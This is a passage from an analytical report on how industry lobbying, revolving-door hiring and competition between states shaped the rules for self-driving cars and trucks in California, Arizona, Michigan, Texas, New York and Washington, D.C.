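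Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that introducing self-driving cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. But that argument depends on knowing that the cars are at least slightly safer, which nobody had shown for Cruise by August 2023.

Regulators can also use tests to keep very poor systems off public roads. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a University of Michigan track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. This result does not apply to Waymo's software, and this kind of test cannot prove that a good system will handle every surprise on the road.

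The need for road data is a weak defense of the 2023 vote in particular. Cruise and Waymo were already giving free driverless rides, so the CPUC could have gathered data without letting them charge. Waymo was running about 100 cars in San Francisco at a time. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 3.7 million miles in a year. Human drivers would have had about five injury crashes over that distance, so a year of data would have been enough to detect a very bad record. The CPUC could also have counted how often the cars blocked fire engines. Waiting would have cost the companies a year of fares and delayed any safety benefit from a larger service.

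The same defense is much stronger for the DMV's decision in 2018, when no company could yet collect driverless mileage on California's public roads. Limiting a permit to a few cars would also have reduced the harm if they drove badly.

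## How much did industry lobbying change the rules?

Companies asked for looser rules at almost every stage, and they often got them. Lobbying is a good explanation for a change only where officials had no convincing reason of their own to make it. Refusals are evidence against industry control, because a regulator that serves an industry should rarely refuse its requests.

### Google and the December 2015 draft

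The California DMV's first draft required a licensed driver and manual controls, which ruled out the car Google was building. Google said the same day that it was "gravely disappointed" (Korosec, 2015, *Google Is ‘Disappointed’ With California’s New Self-Driving Cars Rules*).

At a DMV workshop on January 28, 2016, the head of Google's self-driving project, Chris Urmson, warned the agency not to assume that a person behind the wheel would make driving safer (Pritchard, 2016, *Regulators get input—sort of—on self-driving car rollout*). Google and the traditional carmakers also wanted to certify their own cars instead of facing an outside test. When a carmakers' representative objected to the test, the DMV's lawyer, Brian Soublet, asked for a proposed fix.

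At another workshop, a Google manager told the DMV that it was taking "a dangerous route" by planning a government process for measuring safety. Google argued that state officials could not fully understand the technology and offered to show them its own safety process, according to *Google Cautions California DMV Not to Over-Regulate Self-Driving Cars*.

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Workshop* (2016), an agenda for a second meeting that February, listed the disputed points, including the exclusion of driverless cars, the outside test, the leasing rules and the reports on cars in public use. The DMV later dropped or relaxed all four.

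The DMV had reason enough to open a path for driverless cars without Google's lobbying. The 2012 law required the agency to write rules for them, and the DMV had promised to do so when it published the draft. Advocates for blind people also asked for a path, and they were the most vocal speakers at the January workshop. One of them, Jessie Lorenz, a blind mother, wanted a self-driving car to take her daughter to preschool. Soublet replied that the DMV had to consider the safety of everyone on the road. But a year later the agency cited wider access to travel as a reason for allowing driverless tests, which was close to the advocates' argument. Google may have sped up the change, since the DMV reversed its position in nine months.

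Lobbying better explains why the DMV replaced the outside test with certification by the companies themselves. The DMV's worry about inconsistent results was a reason to drop the test, but not to rely on self-certification instead. Google and the carmakers had requested self-certification, while the campaign group Consumer Watchdog had told the DMV that the original draft was "exactly right".

### Google's contacts in Washington

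Federal policy also moved in Google's favor while the DMV was rewriting its draft. In January 2016 NHTSA wrote that fully automated cars were nearly ready for widespread use, and in February it accepted that software could count as a car's driver under federal law. These statements gave the DMV a reason to change its draft, but Google had been lobbying federal officials too.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars* describes emails and government records from 2011 to 2016, a period when Google and NHTSA met at least two dozen times. In January 2012, when Florida was considering a bill on self-driving cars, a Google lobbyist offered to put NHTSA's chief counsel in touch with state officials. NHTSA's deputy head, Ron Medford, told Urmson to call him "whenever you want", and soon afterwards joined Google. In April 2013 David Edelman,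 a White House adviser who was preparing policy on self-driving cars, asked Google for its "top priorities".

These records show that Google had unusually good access, but they are weaker evidence of what that access achieved. The Tech Transparency Project counts NHTSA's May 2013 policy as a win for Google, but in it NHTSA advised states to allow self-driving cars only for testing. NHTSA also encouraged states to collect disengagement data, and the California DMV cited that advice four years later when it refused to abolish its disengagement reports.

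The group also writes that California's 2012 law required a steering wheel and a licensed driver, but the law allowed for cars without a driver. The description fits the DMV's 2015 draft much better. The emails about individual states date from 2012, before the DMV had written any rules, and don't show a federal official pressing the DMV to change its 2015 draft.

### What companies asked for in 2017

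The DMV had to summarize and answer public comments on its formal proposal of March 2017, which makes it easier to compare requests with results. For example, a coalition letter published by the R Street Institute (2018), a free-market think tank, asked the DMV to remove all requirements about the safety letter to NHTSA, arguing that a state could not make a voluntary federal letter compulsory. The DMV removed them only after NHTSA had stopped asking for the letters, so the federal change explains the timing better than the coalition's request does.

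The table shows how the California DMV answered some of the other requests.

| Request | Who made it | DMV's decision | Another possible reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the liability clause | Waymo, and lawyers for injured people | Granted | Both sides wanted it |
| Stop requiring sensor data from after a collision | Commenters the DMV did not name | Granted | The 2012 law mentions only data from before a collision |
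| Specify which changes to a car need new approval | Commenters at the hearing and in writing | Granted, with a list of five | Companies needed to know when to apply |
| Drop the rule that a commercially available tool must be able to read crash data | Waymo | Refused | A federal rule for ordinary data recorders requires one |
| Give up the power to suspend permits for cars under a federal recall | Waymo | Refused | The DMV's duty to ensure safety |
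| Reconsider disengagement reports | General Motors and others | Refused | The reports helped the DMV understand the tests |
| Allow fares in test cars | Commenters the DMV did not name | Refused | Money should not be a motive for testing |
| Allow heavy trucks | Several commenters, including a technology trade group | Postponed | Trucks raise different safety questions |

Companies won many changes of detail but lost on several points that mattered to them, including fares and trucks.

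The change to crash data is the hardest to explain without lobbying. In March, the DMV wanted cars to keep sensor data for at least five seconds after a collision, or until the car stopped if that took longer. It later deleted this requirement to match the 2012 law, over the objections of lawyers for injured people and an insurers' association. But the law set a minimum and let the DMV add any safety requirements it thought necessary, a power the agency relied on when it refused Waymo's request about recalls. Data from after a collision can also matter, as it did in the 2023 Cruise crash.

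Companies sometimes asked for stricter rules. Apple suggested that driverless test cars should have to meet the safe-stop requirement that the DMV had proposed only for cars in public use. The October revision partly did this by requiring driverless test cars to be Level 4 or 5, which means they must be able to stop safely on their own.

Industry also outnumbered consumer and road-safety groups among the commenters. Of the 35 parties that commented on the October revision, 16 were carmakers, technology companies or their associations, and five were consumer or road-safety groups, including the lawyers for injured people. The number of commenters on each side doesn't decide a rulemaking, but a company with specialist lawyers can propose exact wording for every clause, as Waymo did, which helps when the agency's own lawyer is asking for specific fixes.

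### Uber and the governor of Arizona

Arizona had no comparable public process, so the evidence about Uber's influence comes mainly from emails between the company and Governor Doug Ducey's staff. The Guardian obtained the emails through public records requests and reported on them in March 2018, ten days after the fatal crash in Tempe.

Arizona Governor Ducey's relationship with Uber began before self-driving cars arrived. According to VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber*, Ducey ordered a state agency early in 2015 to stop citing Uber's drivers under the taxi laws. He then pushed through a law legalizing ride-hailing, which his predecessor had vetoed. CBS News' *Arizona's relationship with Uber under scrutiny* reports that Ducey announced a $25,000 gift from Uber to the University of Arizona on the same day in August 2015 that he signed the order welcoming self-driving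 cars.

Ducey's staff later set up meetings for Uber and helped it approach Phoenix officials about a ban at the city's airport. In July 2016 Uber asked the governor's office to tweet about its food delivery service, and Ducey did so the next day. One of his senior aides was invited to work from Uber's San Francisco offices but did not do so.

In the most disputed email, from August 2016, an Uber executive told Ducey's deputy chief of staff that tests with safety drivers would begin that weekend. 12 News, which got its own copy of the emails, quotes the executive asking for "someone discreet in Phoenix PD" whom Uber could tell about the tests. CBS News instead describes this as a request for the governor's aide to send someone discreet to the police.

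The Guardian reported that the state had let Uber test in secret. Ducey's spokesman, Patrick Ptak, called this "categorically false" and pointed to news stories about the tests from 2016. He had a good case about the program as a whole, since Ducey had publicly invited such tests a year earlier and Waymo had been driving in the state since April. But neither Uber nor the state had to tell residents when or where Uber's tests would start, and the word "discreet" suggests that Uber did not want much attention. 12 News concluded that the existence of the tests was no secret, but that the companies operated in secrecy because they did not have to report anything.

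Published accounts show that Ducey and Uber did each other favors, but not that any request from Uber changed the wording of Ducey's order. Ducey supported light regulation in general, and Waymo benefited from the same policy. The emails are better evidence that Ducey wanted Uber to succeed than that Uber changed his mind. His closeness to Uber may still have made his staff less likely to ask whether the company was supervising its safety drivers.

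### General Motors' bills

Some companies lobbied for rules that would keep others out. In 2016 General Motors backed a set of Michigan bills that authorized fleets of driverless taxis. As first written, the bills would have let only vehicle manufacturers take part, according to the law professor Bryant Walker Smith in Stanford CIS's *Michigan moves forward with autonomous vehicle testing*. That would have excluded Google and Uber.

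After Waymo complained, Michigan's legislators added a way for technology companies to qualify. Fox Business' *GM, Tech Industry at Loggerheads Over Self-Driving Cars* describes similar wording in an Illinois bill, which treated a company as a manufacturer if it had tested for more than a million miles on public roads. Waymo had driven more than 2.5 million. Lobbying is the simplest explanation for an exception that suited the company that had just complained, though a million test miles could also be a reasonable sign of experience.

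General Motors then promoted the Michigan law as a model. Lowy (2017), in *GM bill is self-driving and self-interested*, found similar bills in Georgia, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts and Tennessee. Lowy wrote that these bills lacked Michigan's compromise wording, although Fox Business found it in the Illinois bill. The company's lobbyist, Harry Lightsey, said the bills "aren't being introduced at GM's urging", but several legislators contradicted him. Mike Zalewski of Illinois said General Motors had approached him, and William Ferguson of Maryland said he introduced his bill at the company's urging.

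Ferguson also hoped that General Motors would expand a factory near Baltimore. He first said its lobbyists had told him the company would look more favorably on expansion if Maryland had such a law, then clarified that they had promised nothing. General Motors had given several of the bills' sponsors in Illinois and Tennessee between $2,000 and $3,500 each. A month before introducing his bill, one Tennessee sponsor received $2,000, which he said was unrelated to the bill. Donations this small are unlikely to have bought a law, and jobs at a local factory probably mattered more to a legislator.

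Lightsey argued that unsafe cars from one company could turn the public against all of them. The Uber crash in Tempe a year later gave that argument some support. But making cars did not guarantee safe self-driving software, as General Motors found with its subsidiary Cruise. General Motors also supported loosening some rules. In the same month that Lightsey made his argument, it asked Congress to change federal vehicle standards so that companies could deploy self-driving cars, according to Fortune's *GM and Toyota Are Lobbying Congress for Looser Self-Driving Car Rules* (2017).

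Rivals could stop these bills more easily than consumer groups could. A coalition of Ford, Lyft, Uber, Volvo and Waymo opposed them. In Arizona, Ducey's staff and legislators met General Motors and its competitors in January 2017, and everyone except General Motors argued against the company's proposal. State senator Bob Worsley called the proposal protectionist. Colorado legislator Faith Winter declined to introduce a version because she did not want to "pick winners and losers".

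### From regulator to company and back

Several people who argued the industry's case in California had worked for NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Ron Medford spoke for Waymo at the DMV's hearing in April 2017. David Strickland, a former head of NHTSA, spoke for the coalition that had opposed General Motors' bills. Paul Hemmersbaugh, a former NHTSA chief counsel, represented General Motors, and Mark Rosekind, also a former head of NHTSA, wrote on behalf of Zoox.

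The Tech Transparency Project counts at least five senior federal transport officials who worked on self-driving rules and then left for Google, its lobbying firms or trade associations it helped fund. The Campaign for Accountability's *Google Enlisted Obama Officials to Lobby States on Driverless Cars*, a summary of the same research, gives the number as six.

Former officials know how an agency makes decisions, and they could speak with authority when companies complained that California was intruding on NHTSA's work. Even so, the DMV kept the disengagement reports that Hemmersbaugh's company questioned, and it refused several of Waymo's requests. Not every former official sided with industry, either. One former head of NHTSA joined safety advocates who accused the Obama administration of "undue haste".

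Medford's case is more troubling because he offered Google easy access while he was still a regulator, shortly before he joined the company. The emails don't show that he was already discussing a job, but a regulator who might want to work for a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

John Reynolds worked at the CPUC from 2013 to 2019, became a lawyer for Cruise, and returned to the CPUC as a commissioner in 2022. In August 2023 he voted to let Cruise and Waymo expand in San Francisco. Mission Local reported that he had stayed out of votes on self-driving cars for his first year, as the law required. Bob Stern, who helped write California's political ethics law, said Reynolds was legally free to vote.

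Reynolds said he was using his familiarity with the technology and criticized opponents for relying on anecdotes. Commissioners need expertise, and banning everyone who has worked in the industry would make it harder to find. But without Reynolds, only two of the five commissioners would have voted yes, which might not have been enough. One year is a short time when a regulator has to judge a former employer's main business.

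### The truck bill of 2023

The following month, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 316, which would have required a safety operator in every self-driving truck over 10,000 pounds. The bill would also have stopped state agencies from considering permits for driverless trucks until 2029, according to Safety+Health's *California governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. It had passed the legislature with overwhelming support from both parties.

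The fullest account of the lobbying is an investigation by The Lever, republished as 404 Media's *Lobbyists Push Self-Driving Trucks Law Through California, No Safety Operators Required*. The title is misleading, since the lobbyists were trying to stop a law. The investigation lists what five companies and associations had spent by September 2023:

- Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association: $90,000
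- Waymo: $80,000
- Aurora: $75,000
- Silicon Valley Leadership Group: $56,000
- Daimler Trucks: $32,000

These sums total $333,000, but they also cover other bills and regulations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members included Aurora, Cruise and Waymo, also bought a $263.64 dinner for two officials from the governor's business development office. That office later wrote to the bill's author opposing the bill, which was an unusual step.

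A dinner costing about $130 a person probably did not change state policy. The business office exists to attract investment, and it said it opposed the bill to encourage innovation and jobs. The dinner is better evidence of access than of influence, although the office said it had met people on both sides. Unions also applied pressure. The Teamsters, which represents truck drivers, sent a convoy of trucks from Los Angeles to the state capitol and warned Newsom that it would never let him forget a veto.

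Newsom called the bill "unnecessary" because the 2012 law already let the DMV regulate heavy trucks. That reason has held up fairly well, since the DMV used that power to adopt truck rules in 2026. But the bill's supporters also wanted to protect drivers' jobs, and a safety rule could not do that. Newsom promised only to study the effect on employment.

Newsom's veto of the bill to require drivers in autonomous trucks was a victory for the industry because it left the decision with the DMV, which had already said that it would write separate rules for trucks. Companies had warned that the bill would push their business out of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Require Drivers in Autonomous Trucks* (2023). The veto did not put driverless trucks on the road. FreightWaves reported that heavy self-driving trucks still needed human safety drivers, but the DMV did not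 yet allow tests of such trucks even with a safety driver.

### Waymo's mixed results since 2025

Waymo has lobbied hard in San Francisco even though the city cannot refuse a driverless service. In 2025 it reported 678 contacts with city officials, more than any other firm and about a sixth of the total, according to Mission Local (2026). Waymo then won permission to serve the city's airport and to drive on a car-free part of Market Street.

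The city has a say over both places. The California DMV confirmed in 2018 that the state's definition of a public road excludes airport roads, so a state permit does not give a company access to the airport. Lobbying may well have helped Waymo there, but the company also had a much longer safety record by 2025 than in 2023, when the city opposed it.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Waymo paid for a lobbying campaign in Washington, D.C., while council members put off a decision until the city's transport department finished a study. The study had been due by law in fall 2022. Waymo also tried to persuade council members who were worried about job losses that it would create jobs. In August it gave reporters a tour of a maintenance center and promised "hundreds of jobs". CleanTechnica's *Waymo Jacks Up Lobbying In Washington, DC* (2026) reported that the council was considering a bill that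 would allow 200 robotaxis, with no service before 2028. Waymo estimated that the city had more than 3,000 ride-hailing cars.

Waymo did worse in New York. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities outside New York City opt into driverless taxi pilots. The state's motor vehicle department would have set the conditions, and each company would have paid a $1 million fee. Hochul withdrew the plan on February 19 because it lacked support, including in the legislature. SiliconANGLE's *New York reverses plans to allow robotaxis in major blow to Waymo* (2026) estimates that Waymo had spent about $1.8 million on lobbying in the state since 2019.

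Streetsblog Empire State (2026) reports that Waymo spent $1.1 million in the first half of 2026, while Uber and a group it funded spent $13.8 million on a campaign that included changes to car insurance law. Uber got most of the changes it wanted. The outlet links each company's result to its spending, but the comparison is weak because the two companies wanted different laws. Hochul also withdrew the robotaxi plan less than two months into the six-month period, so Waymo may have spent some of its $1.1 million after the decision.

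Opposition from organized groups explains the withdrawal better. Labor unions and some street safety advocates were skeptical, and two legislators had sponsored a bill to ban robotaxis, according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). Disability advocates and upstate business groups, who wanted more ways to travel, questioned the withdrawal.

The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, welcomed the withdrawal, backed the ban and wanted the state to study the effects of driverless taxis. Uber has an interest in a slower introduction because robotaxis could take its customers. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Liam Denning noted that some of the biggest one-day falls in Uber's share price coincided with news about Waymo or Tesla, and he interpreted Uber's efforts to "slow and shape" the change as a sign of anxiety. A gradual introduction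 can still be good policy even if it benefits a competitor.

New York City also let Waymo's test permit for eight cars expire on March 31, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani showed no eagerness to renew it, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026).

### Capture or agreement?

Many officials already wanted what the companies wanted. California's legislature planned for driverless cars in 2012, Ducey campaigned against many kinds of regulation, and Newsom's business office was responsible for attracting investment. Lobbying such officials for looser rules may affect the details and timing of the rules without changing the officials' aims.

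The California DMV acted against Uber, Cruise and Waymo in turn, whereas a regulator captured by the industry would probably have kept protecting them even after they caused trouble. Arizona Governor Doug Ducey also suspended Uber's tests, but only after the company had stopped them itself.

A milder kind of capture is more plausible, in which regulators depend on companies for information and come to see problems as the companies do. The DMV let developers judge whether their own cars were safe, and the CPUC relied on company reports that left out many incidents in which cars blocked streets and fire engines. 404 Media reports that when someone requested records about Waymo's San Francisco service in 2022, the DMV invited the company to sue the agency to prevent their release. Agencies often let companies defend their trade secrets in court, but this made the public depend on Waymo's willingness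 to disclose safety information.

Opponents did best where they could reach the officials who made the decision. Labor persuaded California's legislature to pass the truck bill, but the governor could veto it. Before the CPUC's 2023 vote, the Teamsters and the state labor federation opposed the expansion, while local unions of electricians and janitors supported it after signing agreements with Cruise. San Francisco's entire Board of Supervisors also opposed the expansion, but it had no vote. In Washington, D.C., by contrast, Waymo needs the council's approval.

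## Did competition between governments push the rules down?

A company has more influence over a state's rules if it can take its test cars elsewhere. In what critics call a race to the bottom, states that want the same companies may each loosen their rules to avoid losing them, until all have weaker rules than they would have chosen alone.

Competition between governments can push rules down only if companies can move easily. Test fleets can, and Uber's cars were in Arizona within days of leaving San Francisco. Officials must also see gains they can take credit for. Pittsburgh requires companies to report each year how many jobs their tests support and uses the figures to publicize new jobs, according to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021).

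For competition to push rules down, the harm must also stay where the cars are. A crash in Arizona injures nobody in California, so California's officials have little reason to object to Arizona's rules or to negotiate a common minimum. Local harm can also discourage a state from loosening its rules, because the state that attracts the test cars also gets the crashes. But the jobs come at once, and a serious crash may not happen for years. Finally, officials must change the rules when companies leave or threaten to leave.

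Rules can also become more alike without governments competing. Officials may learn by studying what happened elsewhere and adopting what worked, or they may imitate other states by copying their rules without checking the results. Learning can make rules stricter, as in Pennsylvania, where officials said the Tempe crash had influenced their guidance.

In *The Future of AI Is in the States* (*Business and Politics*, 2023), Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues explain how companies can use differences between states' rules. A company can develop its product where the rules suit it, then press other states to change theirs. State legislators help when they point to rival states, especially neighbors, and warn that people and businesses will move there. But differing rules also cost companies money, since each new state adds rules to study and follow. A company may therefore prefer one moderately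 strict set of rules to fifty different ones.

### Michigan's law of December 2016

Michigan Governor Rick Snyder signed four bills on self-driving cars on December 9, 2016. The state had previously allowed only manufacturers' tests, under tighter restrictions (Automotive Fleet, *Michigan Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Laws*). The new law let self-driving cars use public roads without a driver or a steering wheel. It also treated the driving system, when switched on, as the driver for certain legal purposes (Michigan Legislature, *Automated Vehicles; Driving & Testing*). Krisher reported that the law contained few specific regulations and left many decisions to the companies (*Michigan lets autonomous cars on roads without human driver*, 2016).

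Snyder spoke openly about competition, saying that adapting the state's policies to new technology would keep Michigan "the leader the rest of the world sees as its biggest competition". In Michigan Economic Development Corporation's *Driving Innovation* (2016), he promised to protect the public while letting the industry grow "without overly burdensome regulations". *Michigan Just Passed the Most Permissive Self-Driving Car Laws in the Country* (Korosec, 2016) says the bills were meant to restore the state as the center of automotive innovation when Silicon Valley was getting much of the attention.

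This is good evidence that rivalry with California influenced Michigan, but not that Michigan would otherwise have kept the safety driver. Carmakers backed the bills, and the legislature might have passed them to help the state's own industry even if no other state had been trying to attract it.

Some people in Michigan regarded the law as a competitive asset. In March 2018, after California approved its own driverless rules, the lawyer William Orlewicz wrote in *Michigan Must Compete for New Mobility Investments* (2018) that the change "chips away at Michigan's regulatory advantage." The piece came from Ann Arbor SPARK, which promotes local economic development. Orlewicz recommended a Florida bill that would clarify insurance requirements, set out when cars must communicate with the police, and remove local obstacles. Only removing local obstacles would clearly loosen the rules, and he did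 not propose cutting safety requirements.

Virginia officials advertised the state's lack of rules against autonomous vehicles. Governor Terry McAuliffe said he would make the state the "capital of autonomous vehicles", according to the German Marshall Fund's *How Not To Prepare For the Self-Driving Revolution*. The state's transportation director invited companies to run pilot programs there, saying, "We have no rules that prohibit autonomous vehicles, no law." Competition of this kind can discourage a state from adding a safeguard, and this effect is hard to detect because no rule changes.

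Legislators in other states also tried to copy Michigan's law. WilmerHale's *The SAVe Act* (2017) reported similar bills in at least six other states, including Oregon and the states where General Motors had promoted the idea. None of the six had enacted one by April 2017. Much of the copying came from the company's lobbying, so the bills are weak evidence that states were competing to admit every company.

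### Did California respond to Michigan and Uber?

California proposed its driverless rules in March 2017, three months after Michigan's law and Uber's move to Arizona. Poulos (2017) quoted a Bloomberg report saying that the proposals "follow a Michigan law passed in December". IEEE Spectrum's *California Gives the Green Light to Self-Driving Cars* called the proposals a bold attempt to regain the state's place as a pioneer.

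But on September 30, 2016, ten weeks before Snyder signed Michigan's bills, the California DMV published a draft with a path to driverless testing. The 2012 law also required the DMV to write rules for cars without a driver. So the events of December cannot explain why California decided to allow driverless tests.

Competition could still have influenced the rules before the March proposal. Carmakers and technology companies had complained for months that California's earlier draft was harsh compared with other states' rules, according to a news report republished by Consumer Watchdog. But a company can cite another state's looser rules without moving there, so competition is hard to separate from ordinary lobbying.

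Uber's departure also does little to explain what California changed. Uber left over the testing permit, and its test cars had people in the front seats, so allowing cars without safety drivers would not have settled that dispute. California kept both the permit and the reporting rules, and Uber accepted them. Uber received permission to test two cars in California the same week the DMV published its proposal, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Consumer Watchdog republished as *State DMV Backs Allowing Self-Driving Cars With No Human on Board*.

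Competition better explains why the DMV deleted a requirement between September and March. As IEEE Spectrum reported, companies no longer had to test in California before offering their cars to the public. The change would have suited a company that had done its driverless testing in Michigan or Arizona.

The DMV also dropped the requirement for local consent. Its chief counsel, Brian Soublet, gave a practical reason, saying that getting permission for a car designed to cross three jurisdictions would be "a tough task". The DMV may have made this change late. The agency still said in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2017) that companies must provide "written support" from the place where they would test, although the proposed rule required only notice and coordination. A late change would fit a reaction to December's events, but the mismatch could also be a drafting mistake.

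Officials did say they wanted to keep the companies in California. Soublet told the Chronicle that opening a path to driverless testing would "encourage these companies to continue their work in California". The state's transport secretary, Brian Kelly, said that more manufacturers were testing in California than in any other state and that the rules would continue the state's leadership, according to SCVNews' *DMV Releases Proposed Rules for Driverless Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). Neither official said the state had weakened a safety requirement to match a rival. The DMV also denied that its attitude to self-driving cars had changed, according to *California is Warming Up to Self-Driving Cars Without a Human Driver*, a news report republished by Consumer Watchdog.

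Experts disagreed about how permissive California's proposal was. Nidhi Kalra, the RAND researcher, compared what companies had to do during tests. She told the Chronicle that the proposal was "reasonably competitive" but still more restrictive than other states' rules, partly because most states did not require disengagement reports. Ryan Calo, a law professor, was worried about letting companies certify their own cars for public use. He told IEEE Spectrum that the proposal would make California "the most consciously permissive jurisdiction in the world". Both descriptions were reasonable, which shows how hard it is to rank states from strict to lax.

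Kalra also doubted that companies would leave. She said they had come to Silicon Valley for its "culture, environment, resources, talent" and would stay unless the rules stifled them.

Arizona Governor Doug Ducey's order of March 1, 2018 may have been a response to California's rules, which had received final approval three days earlier. The Next Web's *States are competing to get autonomous vehicles on the road* (2018) described this as a sign of an "interstate arms race" but said the timing could be a coincidence. Three days is also a short time to write such an order from scratch. But Randazzo had reported that Ducey wanted Arizona to remain the most permissive state, and California's new rules gave him an obvious reason to act.

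### What the permit counts show

The number of companies with permits to test in California more than quadrupled in just over two years while the safety driver requirement was in force. If the requirement had been pushing companies out of the state, that number should have fallen or stopped growing.

| Date | Companies | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | 11 | Safety driver required; first draft leaves driverless cars out |
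| September 2016 | 15 | Safety driver required; new draft includes driverless tests |
| March 2017 | 21, 23 or 27 | Safety driver required; formal driverless proposal |
| October 2017 | 42 | Safety driver required; revised proposal |
| February 2018 | 50 | Safety driver required; driverless rules approved |
| April 2025 | 31 | Driverless testing legal for seven years |

The first figure comes from a list of companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, in *California Says Driverless Cars Need Drivers*. The California DMV gave the second figure in its invitation to discuss the September draft. SCVNews published the October 2017 figure. The February 2018 figure appears in PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018).

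For March 2017, the DMV reported 21 companies testing in its formal notice, 23 in its statement of reasons, and 27 permit holders in its press release. The counts may differ because some companies held permits without testing, or because the DMV drafted the longer documents earlier. By any of these counts, the number of companies rose after Uber left.

The permit counts show that companies were willing to apply under the existing rules, but not how much they tested, since a company with one idle car counts as much as Waymo. A company could also keep its California permit and do its most advanced tests elsewhere. Waymo did this when it ran cars around Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel before California allowed it.

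Arizona looks more successful than California when measured by the number of cars. California had licensed 180 self-driving cars for testing in March 2017, according to the Chronicle article. A year later, The Next Web reported that Arizona had more than 600. The figures are from different years, and Arizona's is probably less reliable because the state issued no testing permits.

The counts also can't show what would have happened if California had planned to keep the safety driver indefinitely. At least 35 of the 50 companies in February 2018 had joined since the September 2016 draft, so they could have expected the requirement to end. Some may have applied to get ready for driverless tests.

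The later decline in the number of companies is another reason for caution. By April 2025 only 31 companies were testing with safety drivers, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025). Six were allowed to test without them, and three had deployment permits. Looser rules had not prevented the decline, and changes in the industry, such as the end of Cruise's robotaxi business, probably mattered more.

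### Texas: clear rules, then more state control

Texas passed a law in 2017 that set statewide rules for self-driving cars and barred cities from making their own. Drive.ai, a Silicon Valley start-up, then deployed its first shuttle vans in Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Its chief executive, Sameep Tandon, described Texas as a happy medium between heavily regulated California and lax Arizona, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*.

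Companies do not always seek the weakest rules, or Drive.ai would have preferred Arizona. Tandon's explanation suggests that some companies value knowing what the rules are, perhaps because a governor can change an executive order more easily than a legislature can change a law. William Peduto, then Pittsburgh's mayor, likewise said that companies looked for clear rules and local officials with experience of testing, according to The Regulatory Review.

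Besides offering clear rules, Texas was helping Drive.ai find customers. The state was arranging agreements with Drive.ai and two other companies so that cities could hire one of them without a long purchasing process. In Arlington, Drive.ai planned to carry football fans to Dallas Cowboys games. The state's help gave the company another reason to praise Texas's regulations.

Cities also lost control under the clear statewide rules. Christopher Poe of the Texas A&M Transportation Institute said that overriding local laws had spared companies "onerous requirements". San Francisco's officials would probably have said those requirements protected their streets.

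Rules were only one influence on where companies tested. Axios reported that Waymo, Uber and Cruise tested in California and Pennsylvania because they had offices there and could practice on city streets. Douglas Shinkle of the National Conference of State Legislatures pointed out that much testing took place in warm, sunny states, where conditions were easier for the cars. Arizona and Texas had both good weather and light regulation, so it is unclear from their success which of the two attracted companies.

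Texas later moved in the other direction, taking steps in 2025 and 2026 towards requiring companies to get state authorization for driverless operation. If states were competing to have the loosest rules, Texas should have avoided adding conditions while rivals such as Arizona required little more than a written statement. One possible reason for the change is that companies find it harder to relocate as they grow. A company can truck three test cars to another state, but it cannot easily move its depots, local staff and regular passengers. The change counts against a one-way race to the bottom, but it does not show that Texas became strict, because authorization may still require little evidence of safety.

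### California's ban on heavy trucks

The evidence of competition in California is stronger for trucks than for cars. A company developing long-haul trucks doesn't need San Francisco's crowded streets and could test on highways in states without a ban. An opinion article in Chamber Business News, *Arizona’s agility as self-driving vehicle testbed*, listed several companies testing trucks in Arizona and called California "inhospitable" to the technology.

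In a 2022 letter, the industry warned California that it could lose business because of its ban on heavy self-driving trucks. Companies that wanted the ban lifted had an interest in making the threat sound serious. The warning did not stop legislators from trying to tighten the rules. In May 2023 the State Assembly voted 54 to 3 for a bill that would have required a human in every heavy self-driving truck, but the governor later vetoed it.

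When the California DMV proposed in April 2025 to lift its ban on self-driving heavy trucks, it wrote that companies were testing such trucks in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, and that California was the only state with a regulation explicitly prohibiting them. The DMV had not pointed to other states when it rejected a ban on driverless cars in 2017.

The DMV may have referred to other states because it was worried about losing the industry, or because their experience had shown it that the trucks were ready for testing. The proposal supports both explanations. A company could count up to 400,000 miles driven elsewhere towards the 500,000 test miles it needed before removing the safety driver, as long as it gave the DMV a summary of its collisions, disengagements and braking. This would let California learn from tests in other states and make it cheaper for companies that had gone to Texas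 or Arizona to come back.

The DMV was slow to allow heavy self-driving vehicles. In 2016 it promised to write rules for them later, and in 2018 it said it would begin studying them with the Highway Patrol. It allowed only light trucks in 2019 and did not allow heavy ones until April 2026. It would probably have acted much sooner if its main fear had been losing companies. It also required far more testing than Arizona, which sets no minimum mileage. Competition may have helped end the ban, but it did not bring California's requirements down to the level of competing states.

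### What studies of the states found

In *Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy in the American States*, Robles and Mallinson (2024) used interviews and a statistical analysis of pairs of states to study why states adopt these laws. This type of analysis examines what makes one state in a pair more likely to adopt a policy that the other already has. For example, it can test whether states more often follow those with similar politics.

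Penn State professors interviewed 13 officials from 12 states and concluded that learning, rather than competition, was the main reason for early adoption of self-driving car policies, according to the university's *Lehigh Valley, Harrisburg professors win best research article award*. Income per person, political ideology and economic uncertainty also influenced which states adopted them. Organizations that bring state governments together, and partnerships with companies, helped officials learn.

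The California DMV, for example, said that it had worked closely with NHTSA and the association of state motor vehicle administrators on a model policy for states, and that its September 2016 draft used the policy's division of federal and state duties.

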